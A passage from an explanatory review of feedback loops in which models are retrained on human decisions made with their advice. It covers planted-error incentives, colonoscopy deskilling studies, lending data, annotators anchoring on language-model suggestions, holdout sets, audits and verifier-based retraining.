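The experiments with people neither confirm nor refute the paradox. The knapsack participants in the bonus groups had no model to check. In the emissions task, 57% of the scored figures were wrong, while the paradox concerns systems that are nearly always right. According to the theory, rewards should be particularly effective when errors are so common, so the lack of an effect raises doubts about its assumption that such small sums influence people at all. Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit the theory better, since they took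 longer over each application with the weaker model, although he varied the model and not the pay.

### Bonuses for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying workers to correct planted errors, which don't become rarer as the model improves. On a random share *ρ* of tasks, called *sentinel tasks*, the employer knows the right answer but shows the worker a wrong suggestion. The worker earns a bonus *b* for each of these suggestions she corrects. She can't tell which tasks are sentinel tasks, so she has to check them all.

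In the simplest case, a little more effort now earns her *ρb*, and she chooses *e* = *ρb*. With one planted error in every ten tasks and a bonus of 5, her effort is 0.5, whether the model's own error rate is 10% or 1%. She corrects half of the planted errors, so the bonuses cost

0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.25

per task, compared with 49.75 for rewarding every right answer at an error rate of 1%. In the retraining example, errors would halve in every round without any increase in the bonus. The employer would have to keep the planted suggestions out of the training data, or replace them with the right answers.

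Labelling companies have long mixed in "gold" items with known answers to check on their workers. These checks rarely catch workers who copy the model's suggestions, because the suggestions are usually right. If the model is wrong on 1% of gold items, a worker who copies every suggestion passes 99 of 100 checks on average.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulations, using survey and protein data. They compared it with other ways of spending a labelling budget to estimate an average or a similar quantity, and it needed roughly 70% to 80% less money for equally precise estimates. It still did better when the simulated workers responded to the bonus only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as expected. But these workers chose their effort by the formula, so the simulations don't show how people would behave, and the null results from the bonus experiments are a reason for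 caution.

The scheme also fails if workers can recognise the planted errors. A worker's effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely she thinks it is to be a planted one. If clumsy errors make many of the planted tasks easy to spot and she puts that chance at 2% instead of 10%, her effort on ordinary tasks falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If she can spot every planted error at a glance, she puts no effort into ordinary tasks, and the employer still pays the bonuses.

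In the model, a worker either finds an error or accepts the suggestion, but real workers have other options. If the labels are yes or no, someone who reverses every suggestion without looking corrects all the planted errors. She earns 0.5 per task with no effort, while the honest worker earns 0.25 and puts in effort worth half of that. The employer could prevent this by also planting suggestions that it knows to be right and paying workers to leave them unchanged. If these made up another tenth of the tasks, the reward for each would have to be at least 3.75, which adds 0.375 per task and still leaves the total far below 49.75.

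Planted errors may also make honest workers too suspicious. If the model errs 1% of the time and one task in ten has a planted error, workers see wrong suggestions in about 11% of their tasks. They might respond by overruling more of the correct suggestions, as the recruiters did with good models. The simulations leave out this possible effect.

In a clinic, a deliberately wrong suggestion could harm a patient, since even the diligent worker in the example misses half of the planted errors. A hospital could safely show radiologists old scans with known outcomes, but it can't ask a doctor to examine a past patient again.

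Yin and colleagues recommend using the model's own past mistakes as planted errors because they don't look artificial. But the employer can only reuse mistakes that someone has noticed. If nearly every doctor overlooks the same early sign of pneumonia, those cases stay in the records as bronchitis and never become planted errors. The bonus would then reward doctors for finding the kinds of mistakes they already catch, and the errors that the settled model shares with them would remain.

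## What has been observed in medicine, lending and data annotation?

Outside the laboratory, researchers have observed how clinicians and annotators respond to a model's suggestions, but they have mostly used simulations to study what repeated retraining on those responses would do.

### Simulated retraining in hospitals

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) warned that models could pass the biases of existing clinical practice into later training data, but called such feedback loops "not yet observed in healthcare". Its example came from predictive policing. Police who patrol the places a model picks out record more crime there, and those records train the next model.

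Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated clinical models that are retrained after clinicians begin to act on them, in *Hidden risks of machine learning applied to healthcare* (2020) and *Error amplification when updating deployed machine learning models* (2022). Vaid and colleagues published another simulation in 2023. According to *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running machine learning in hospitals, the main danger is that retraining amplifies errors and increases false positives.

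An invented example shows how false positives can build up. A model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raises 20 false alarms per 1,000 patients. Doctors accept half of them and record sepsis for 10 patients who don't have it. The next model learns to flag patients like those 10 and also makes 20 new false alarms, for a total of 30. If doctors accept a share *a* of all false alarms in each round, the number of false alarms per 1,000 patients settles at 20/(1 − *a*).

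| False alarms that doctors accept | First model | Second | Third | Fourth | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 35 | 37.5 | 40 |
| 90% | 20 | 38 | 54.2 | 68.8 | 200 |

*MLHOps* advises developers to account for this amplification when choosing the alert threshold. In the example, a stricter threshold that halves the new false alarms also halves the final number, but it would miss more patients with sepsis.

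The two rows differ much less in the first four models than in the final ones, so a short trial could easily underestimate the problem. The result also depends on how readily doctors accept false alarms, which a simulation has to assume. Assuming that they accept a fixed share may be unrealistic, because people's reliance on software can change with use, as it did among the hospital radiologists.

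### Endoscopists before and after the software arrived

The best-known evidence from practice concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others, so the same 19 endoscopists kept doing unassisted examinations. The researchers compared these with unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with an average of 27.6 years in practice.

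| Examinations | Patients | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate for unassisted examinations fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms barely changed the estimate. If the software caused the fall, it is an example of carry-over in a real clinic. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such support become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it.

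But the centres also got busier over the same period. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second three. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, argued that the heavier workload could itself have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

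The later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and older patients have many more adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest, so they may have missed part of this difference. On the other hand, the later group included more men, who have more adenomas than women. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, and the researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel.

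Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which detection software raised detection by 8.1 points. If it had helped as much in Poland, and the patients and the endoscopists' skill had stayed the same, the detection rate with the software on would have been about 36%, but it was 25.3%. Either the endoscopists had become worse even with the software's help, the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the software helped much less than in the trials. The study can't separate these explanations. Even the 2.9-point difference between days with and without the software could be due to chance.

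The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. The rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since an unusually high rate in one period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

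In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable interpretation, which they call *skill reallocation*. When software reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to the others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. But for a company that retrains on assisted decisions, the loss of skill matters even while the software works, because the company relies on doctors to spot the growths that the software misses and so add them to the next training set.

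Another letter, by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, raised the issue of sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas and were not included in the study's detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that the effect might be larger for these lesions. They described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

### What happened when a hospital took the software away

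A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that is easier to record than the adenoma detection rate because it requires no laboratory test.

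| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. A moderate loss is still possible, because the interval for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Ordinary learning could also have hidden a loss among the inexperienced endoscopists, whose last phase came on average 17 months after the first.

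Budzyń and colleagues studied unassisted examinations while the endoscopists were still using the software on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues looked at what remained after its removal. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary. That would reassure a hospital planning to switch its software off, but a retraining loop collects its labels while people are still using the software.

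In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without the software did not decline and the best endoscopists improved faster. Pedersen and colleagues give this study limited weight because endoscopists' skills may change over three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so the case for carry-over in medicine rests on one before-and-after comparison.

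This evidence covers only the human half of the loop, since neither the Polish nor the Norwegian team retrained the software on the endoscopists' findings. If a manufacturer did so, laboratory tests on removed tissue could correct the label when a suspected adenoma turned out to be harmless, but not when an endoscopist missed one. If missed adenomas explain the whole fall in Poland, about one in five patients whose adenomas the endoscopists would previously have found were recorded as having none. A model trained on those records would learn to overlook such growths.

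### Loans, where only some applicants get a label

Loan records show whether a customer repaid, which is a fact rather than a loan officer's opinion, but only for applicants who received a loan. As Fybish and Susnjak point out, a lending model's decisions can therefore leave the next model with data only on approved loans. The terms of a loan can also change the outcome, because a high interest rate makes repayment harder.

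Suppose 80% of applicants in a certain group would repay, but the bank's model predicts 70%. If the bank lends to anyone with a predicted rate above 65%, these applicants get loans, 80% of them repay, and retraining corrects the model. If the cut-off is 75%, none of them gets a loan, and the bank never collects the data that would show the mistake. The labels the bank does collect are all right, but it has none for the applicants it rejects, whereas in the diagnosis loop every patient gets a label, which may be wrong.

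*Feedback Loops in Machine Learning* (2024), published in the *Journal of the Association for Information Systems*, studied this kind of process with simulations based on real data. Continuous updating reduced the model's discrimination and improved economic results over time. But people able to override the model could impede this improvement and even make an initially unbiased model discriminatory.

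In the example, the first effect could occur with the cut-off at 65%. The model approves the misjudged group, but loan officers who distrust these applicants and reject them anyway would prevent the repayments that correct the model. With the cut-off at 75%, officers who approve some of the applicants the model rejects would instead create the missing labels. The effect of overriding the model therefore depends on which decisions people change.

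People could make an unbiased model discriminatory even when every label is true. In another example with invented figures, two groups of 1,000 applicants have identical application files, and 80% of each group would repay. The model approves everyone, and the officers then reject 100 people from each group. They know group A well, so the 100 they reject would all have defaulted. They know group B poorly and in effect reject people at random.

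| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, out of 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Receive a loan | 900 | 900 |
| Repay | 800 | 720 |
| Repayment rate in the records | 89% | 80% |

A model trained on these records with group membership as an input will rate group A as safer, although the groups are equally likely to repay. If the bank then raises its cut-off to 85%, it rejects everyone in group B and collects no more evidence about them.

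The 2024 study simulated the retraining and the human overrides, so it shows what can happen under its assumptions, not what banks have experienced. The loop is also hard to check in real lending, because even complete bank records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Annotators who see a language model's suggestions

Data annotation is closer to a pure feedback loop, because people's answers are recorded in order to train or test models. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 online workers to label quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. In the New York set, the workers chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without AI suggestions, while others saw suggestions from either OpenAI's GPT-4 or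 Meta's Llama.

Without help, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had proposed for the New York quotes. When they could see its suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the display. All five annotators agreed with a suggestion in 8% of cases without help and in 38% when the software had already highlighted it. The suggestions made people more confident but did not save time.

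Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the themes that people chose and adds few others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model gave the same answers in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from the change in the labels.

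Experts also move toward a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% when they worked alone to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions, and the model again scored better against the assisted labels. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), annotators rated replies in a dialogue, then saw the problems GPT-4 had detected and could revise their ratings. Their ratings generally moved closer to GPT-4's, although some annotators moved much more than others. In two cases, an annotator went from 3 to 1 when GPT-4's rating was 2, moving twice as far as needed to match it (a weight on advice of 2).

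None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse. Identifying themes is partly a matter of interpretation, and annotators working alone often disagreed, so the majority may have missed some of the themes that GPT-4 added. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either did with the unassisted annotators, which could mean that both were right or that they had learned similar mistakes from similar data. But a person's approval is weak evidence that a label is correct in harder cases, as the errors of definition in Beck and colleagues' experiment showed.

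#### When annotators use a chatbot unasked

A company can record when it shows its annotators a suggestion, but it may not know when they consult a chatbot on their own. Kolt and colleagues cite three studies in connection with this practice but give no figure for how common it is. Labels produced this way look like unassisted ones and can end up in the set that a company keeps as an independent check. If a model agrees with honest annotators on 60% of items and a third of the annotators secretly copy its answers, the measured agreement rises to 73%, although the model has not improved.

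#### What the next language model would learn

A new model that perfectly learned the majority labels from assisted annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment would repeat more than four-fifths of GPT-4's suggestions, compared with two-fifths if it learned the unassisted labels. It would also repeat any mistakes among the accepted suggestions, as in the example where too many doctors switched from pneumonia to bronchitis.

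Training on assisted labels could also change how often the new model reports a given motive. Unassisted annotators found 4 quotes in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. A model trained on the assisted labels would report this motive nearly five times as often, and a researcher using it to study attitudes to vaccines could reach a different conclusion about the same conversations.

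The assisted labels would also score higher on the usual checks of agreement between annotators. When annotators disagree because their opinions differ, as can happen in judgements about hate speech, the next model would lose information about those differences.

These consequences are inferences from one round of labelling. Schroeder and colleagues measured how suggestions change labels and how the new labels change a model's score, but they did not train a new model and show its suggestions to another group.

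### Has anyone followed a deployed system through several rounds?

None of the studies described here followed a deployed system through several retraining rounds and compared each round's decisions with an independent measure of the truth. The endoscopy studies collected data from patients, including laboratory results in Poland, but did not involve retraining. In the clinical and lending simulations, models were retrained, but the researchers assumed how people would behave instead of observing them.

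Such a study may still exist, because a hospital or manufacturer may have audited several versions of a product without describing the process as a feedback loop. Reviews of the theory could easily miss such an audit. Fybish and Susnjak, for example, searched three databases in May 2025 for variants of the phrase "performative prediction" and ended with 84 works. To settle the question, a search would also have to cover product evaluations, regulatory filings and hospital quality reports, which may never use that phrase.

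## How can an operator detect and correct a poor stable point?

Suppose the doctors at two hospitals no longer change any of their model's suggestions.

| | Suggestions that match the recorded diagnosis | Recorded diagnoses that are right |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 100% | 95% |
| System 2 | 100% | 80% |

The operators can see only the first column, which is the same for both systems. More retraining makes no difference, since each new model learns from labels identical to the old model's output. The operator of System 2 needs information from outside the loop to discover that one patient in five gets a wrong diagnosis.

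### Auditing a sample

The most direct way to get it is an audit. The operator draws cases at random and establishes the true diagnosis for each, through a definitive test, a long follow-up or a panel of specialists. About 40 cases are usually enough to tell an accuracy of 95% from one of 80%, but smaller differences take far more. Suppose a system is really right 95% of the time and the operator wants to show that it is better than 92%. To have an 80% chance of succeeding, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, the operator needs

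((1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) / 0.03)² ≈ 570 cases.

At half an hour of a specialist's time per case, 570 cases take 285 hours. Showing that quality rose from 92% to 95% between two rounds takes more cases, about 1,060 in each round, because both figures are estimates.

The operator has to sample from all cases, including those where everyone agreed. Patients whose true diagnosis is already known, for example from a biopsy, are not a representative sample. The reviewers also need to work without seeing the suggestion or the recorded diagnosis, or the audit will repeat the influence it is supposed to measure. If reviewers are right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no diagnosis, and their errors are unrelated to the system's, the required sample grows from 570 cases to about 1,080. If they make the same errors as the doctors, no sample is large enough. Rare diseases are also harder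 to audit, since 570 random patients include only about six with a disease that affects one in a hundred.

An operator who only wants to know whether quality is rising or falling can audit much more cheaply. Doctors raise or lower the model's quality only in the cases where they change its suggestion, so those are the only cases to check. At Hospitals A, B and C, the doctors changed 4 suggestions in every 100. If an audit of 50 changed entries finds 40 corrections and 10 spoiled right answers, the human gain is

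4 × (40 − 10) / 50 = 2.4 points,

give or take about 0.9. A random sample would have to include some 1,250 patients to contain 50 changed entries. This shortcut gives the direction but not the level, and it is useless for the two systems in the table, where nobody changes anything.

The operator can also keep the audited cases as a permanent test for each new model. Under perfect learning, a new model's score on them estimates the quality of the labels it learned from. The operator must keep these cases out of the training data and replace them as patients and diseases change.

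### Deciding some cases without recommendations

Operators can also withhold recommendations for a random share of cases, called a *holdout set*. James Liley and colleagues suggested this in 2021 for scores that predict a patient's risk of illness. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson, Liley and colleagues developed the idea in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022) and worked out how large the set should be.

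Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, and the aspirin prevents some cases. A model retrained on everyone's records would therefore underestimate the risk for similar women, and doctors might stop treating them. Women in the holdout set get the usual care without the score, so their records show the risk when no score guides treatment.

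Retraining without a holdout set might still settle, but on an unhelpful value. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat more intensively the higher the score, it might settle at 30%. That score correctly predicts her risk under the mild treatment it leads to, but it doesn't show how much she needs the full treatment.

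In the diagnosis loop, the operator can use a holdout set to estimate what doctors would record without the software, though those diagnoses may be wrong. If doctors record bronchitis for 60% of coughing patients in the holdout set and 75% of the others, the software has added 15 percentage points. The operator can detect an effect of this size with about 150 patients in each group, without knowing the true diagnoses. But the comparison doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, so the operator has to audit cases from both groups to find out.

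#### How many cases to hold out

A small holdout set trains a poor model, while a large one leaves many patients without help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

*k*<sub>1</sub>*n* + *k*<sub>2</sub>(*n*) × (*N* − *n*),

where *n* of *N* patients are in the holdout set, *k*<sub>1</sub> is the average cost for a patient without a score, and *k*<sub>2</sub>(*n*) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on *n* held-out patients. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the cost is lowest with about 10,300 women in the holdout set, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,300 women and almost the same number of expected cases of pre-eclampsia (8,164 instead of 8,172), so the exact size matters little. They had no access to the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more training.

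Larger populations need a smaller fraction of patients in the holdout set. If the model's squared error is inversely proportional to the size of the holdout set, the best size grows with the square root of the number of patients, so four times as many patients need a set only twice as large.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the excess cost of using holdout sets can grow as slowly as *N*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *N* is the population size. With ordinary retraining, or no retraining, it grows at least in proportion to *N*. If the population were a thousand times larger, the excess cost could rise as little as a hundredfold with holdout sets, compared with at least a thousandfold without them. This advantage depends on the model's error shrinking towards zero as the holdout set grows. That is plausible for pre-eclampsia, which a woman either develops or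 doesn't, but less so when the labels are doctors' diagnoses, because collecting more of them doesn't remove a mistake the doctors share.

#### When the holdout set isn't clean

Doctors who use the software with most of their patients may apply what they learned from it to the others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to patients in the holdout set, which helps as long as those doctors haven't used the software recently. Otherwise, carry-over makes the unassisted labels resemble the model's output, and the operator will underestimate the model's influence. If the software caused the fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists, the examinations they did without it would have been a contaminated holdout set.

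Patients whose doctor ignored the suggestion are no replacement. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against the equivalent shortcut in their setting, training on people who received a score but no treatment. Those people differ from the others because doctors based their choice of whom to treat partly on the score.

#### Is it ethical to withhold help?

In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues examine whether using hold-out sets does good, avoids harm, respects patients' autonomy and treats them justly. They also discuss informed consent, truth-telling and *clinical equipoise*, which is genuine uncertainty among experts about which of two options is better for the patient.

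Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to use a holdout set, because a model that has gone wrong affects everyone, while a holdout set limits any harm from missing scores to a few patients. They accept that this argument fails where going without a score is unacceptable for even one patient. They consider a holdout set easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, which are not life-threatening and which existing practice often detects well enough.

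Equipoise may be easier to establish in the diagnosis loop than for a score with proven benefits. If nobody knows whether the software improves diagnoses, it is also unclear whether patients in the holdout set lose anything by going without it. At the second hospital in the table, those patients would gain if its doctors were right 85% of the time without the software. Once an audit has shown that the software helps, withholding it becomes harder to justify.

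A doctor could instead enter her own diagnosis before the software shows its suggestion. Every patient still benefits from the software, and the operator gets both an unassisted and an assisted judgement of the same case. This takes extra time on every case, and a doctor who knows that help is coming may put less thought into her first answer.

### Recording how each label came about

Withheld recommendations and first answers are of little use later if the operator mixes them with the other labels. Each record should therefore include whether the doctor saw a suggestion, what it was, which version of the model produced it and what she thought beforehand. These records cost almost nothing to store, but an operator who starts late cannot reconstruct the missing ones. Old versions of the model are also worth keeping, because the operator can use two successive updates to estimate the strength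 of the feedback if nothing else has changed.

The records will still omit any chatbot use that a doctor doesn't disclose, and they don't show which labels are wrong. Planted errors can help only with kinds of mistakes that someone already knows about.

### Changing the training data

An operator can try to move a poor stable point by changing what the next model learns from. The lung example shows roughly how much this achieves. The doctors in that example overestimate the damage by 10 points on their own and give advice a weight of 0.6. The first model overestimates by 30 points, and a fifth of every later training set comes from another source. The table gives the model's average error in the end.

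| Source of a fifth of the training data | Doctors' own judgement stays fixed | Doctors' own judgement moves towards the model (*c* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted labels, like the rest | 10 | 14 |
| Unassisted labels from before the software | 10 | 10 |
| Verified labels | 6.2 | 0 |

Keeping old unassisted labels in the training data stops a bad first model from making the doctors' original habit permanently worse, but it would also undo the benefit of a good first model. It is therefore a safeguard for an operator who trusts the doctors' earlier judgement more than the first model. It does not bring the error below 10, because the old labels contain the original habit.

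Verified labels lower the error in both columns. In the right-hand column the error falls to zero because the doctors learn from the improving model, but it eventually halves only about every 20 rounds. Using verified labels to measure the average error of the assisted estimates is more efficient than mixing them in with the rest. Assisted estimates in this example scatter by 6 points, so an audit of 100 scans measures their average error to within about 1.2 points. The operator can then subtract that average from all the labels and remove most of the error in one round, provided the doctors overestimate every kind of scan by about the same amount. Otherwise, each kind needs its own audit.

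Sühr and colleagues recommend that outside experts confirm diagnoses before a company trains on them, or that the company follow up with patients. At a minimum, they write, it should train only on cases where there is enough confidence that the decision was correct. But doctors tend to be most confident about easy cases, and a model trained only on obvious pneumonia learns little about its early stages. And if "confident" means that the doctor and the model agreed, every label from System 2 would qualify.

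### Evidence from models trained on generated data

Researchers have tested similar remedies for model collapse, which can occur when a model trains on its own output. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) add a *verifier*, a person or a better model that selects which generated examples go into the next training set.

Yi and colleagues' theory concerns linear regression, in which a model estimates coefficients *θ\**. The verifier has an approximation of these coefficients, *θ<sub>c</sub>*, which they call its knowledge centre. It accepts an example if the value is close enough to what *θ<sub>c</sub>* predicts. They prove that if the number of accepted examples keeps growing from round to round, the model converges to *θ<sub>c</sub>*. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the limit.

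The model's estimate can pass the true value on its way to the verifier's centre. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 11, the model starts at 7, and each round halves its distance from the centre. The estimate moves to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75, so its error falls from 3 to 1 to 0 and then rises towards 1. An operator who judged the method by its first two rounds would not expect later rounds to make the estimate worse.

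Yi and colleagues then trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images, keeping the 10% that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard measure of distance from real images, it reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. Without a verifier the images got much worse, and with weak verifiers the improvement stopped early or reversed. They also retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds. The summaries improved and then levelled off when a verifier kept the best eighth, and didn't improve without one. That verifier scored each summary against a reference summary, which is like giving the diagnosis company the true diagnoses.

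Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study repeated training without a verifier. Each round adds fresh real data and the latest model's output to a growing pool, and the next model trains on the whole pool. They prove that under mild conditions the model converges to the true distribution. Suppose a share *α* of the added data is real, and the error of a model trained on *n* clean examples falls like *n*<sup>−*p*</sup>. Then the upper bound on the error after *t* rounds falls about as fast as the slower of *t*<sup>−*p*</sup> and *t*<sup>−*α*</sup>. With *p* = 0.5 and one tenth real data, halving that bound takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

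Hardt shows that much of this slowness comes from keeping old output. Suppose each training set is one tenth fresh data and nine tenths output from the latest model, with nothing older. The gap to the true distribution then shrinks by 10% each round and falls to a tenth of its original size within 22 rounds. If the operator instead adds the same mix to a pool that keeps everything, each further tenfold reduction eventually takes ten billion times as many rounds. Discarding old machine-influenced labels and keeping the independent ones therefore helps an operator correct a bad model.

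Wang and colleagues also consider real data with a constant bias. The model then converges to the biased distribution as reliably as it would to the true one. If the bias in new data fades over time, the effect of the earlier bias on the model fades too.

#### Which results apply to human decisions?

The results about where retraining settles probably also apply when people make decisions with the model's advice, although neither paper tested such a loop. Specialists who approve or reject doctors' diagnoses have the same role as the verifier, so a model retrained on the approved diagnoses should move towards what the specialists believe. Unassisted labels have the role of the real data. If doctors share a bias, fresh unassisted labels will bring the model to that bias, as they did in the lung example.

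The speeds are less likely to apply to assisted labels, because the generated data contain only the model's own output, while an assisted label also contains some of the doctor's judgement. So even without fresh data, assisted labels move the model towards the doctors' own view.

Yi and colleagues also assume that the verifier's knowledge stays the same. Specialists who see thousands of the model's suggestions may come to share its errors, which would move the end point too. Filtering can also remove hard cases, a problem that matters more in a clinic than with digits. The image verifier tended to reject kinds of digits that were hard to generate, which made the accepted ones less varied. If specialists only reject wrong diagnoses, the hardest patients disappear from the training data, so specialists also need to supply the correct diagnoses.

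### Designing advice around the way people respond

Changing the advice itself raises the curve *F*, and with it an attracting stable point. Gao and colleagues optimise the display of recommendations. For each case, their system chooses whether to ask a person, what to show them and how to combine their answer with the model's. It is designed to minimise the expected error of the final answer plus the cost of asking.

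The best choice can depend on the type of scan. Suppose that on clear scans, a model is right 97% of the time and doctors who see its suggestion are right 96% of the time, so asking them is not worthwhile. On scans with faint shadows, the model is right 75% of the time, doctors who see its suggestion 78%, and doctors who don't 85%. The best policy for those scans is to ask doctors without showing them the suggestion, if ten more right answers per hundred scans are worth their time.

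Gao and colleagues tested their method on recorded interactions between radiologists and a model, on house-price predictions, and on a classification task with simulated people. It matched or outperformed the alternatives. But the system has to learn how people respond from past cases with known answers. What it has learned may go out of date, because retraining changes the model's errors. The clear scans would also produce no more human labels, so any mistake the model makes on them would remain.

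Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, set limits on two kinds of failure. For example, a doctor lists the diagnoses she considers possible, and the AI replies with its own list. If her list contains the true diagnosis and the AI's doesn't, the advice may lead her to drop the right answer, which they call *counterfactual harm*. If both lists omit the true diagnosis, the AI hasn't added what she missed, which is a failure of *complementarity*. After each case, an algorithm receives the true diagnosis and adjusts how readily the AI includes a diagnosis in its list, to keep both kinds of failure below rates chosen in advance.

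The guarantee requires no assumptions about how people behave, which suits a loop where their behaviour keeps changing. Tightening or loosening the limits predictably changed the accuracy of the final answers, both in a study with crowd workers on picture puzzles and in simulated medical conversations. But the guarantee covers the AI's list, not the doctor's final choice.

The algorithm also needs the truth after every case. If the diagnosis company used the doctor's recorded diagnosis instead, the AI would count as harmful whenever it left out a diagnosis she had listed and then recorded, even if she was wrong, so it would learn to confirm her opinion. Noorani and colleagues' method therefore suits tasks where the correct answer soon becomes known. Keeping the better of two answers is simpler when people can see at once which one is better, as in the knapsack puzzle.

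### When to keep retraining

Retraining without any of these measures is sometimes the right choice. If people never make a model's output worse on average, and each model learns its labels well, Sühr and colleagues' result on collaborative improvement guarantees that quality will not fall. Holding back each update until an audit is complete would delay improvements that come from work people are doing anyway, and patients would get worse advice in the meantime.

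The next model is better than the current one only if the doctors add more quality to the labels than training loses. The operator can estimate how much the doctors add by auditing changed entries, and can measure the loss by testing the next model on permanently audited cases. The operator has to repeat both measurements from time to time, because retraining changes the kinds of errors that remain.

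The operator can also leave a good model alone, which would have been the better choice for the perfect first model in the lung example. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that a well-fitted score needs no update while the true risks stay the same. When those risks change, an old model becomes less accurate each year, and the operator has to weigh that loss against the errors that new labels would introduce.

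Auditing only the suggestions that doctors change becomes less useful with retraining, because doctors change fewer suggestions as the model gets better. Once they stop making changes, the operator needs to audit a random sample of all cases.
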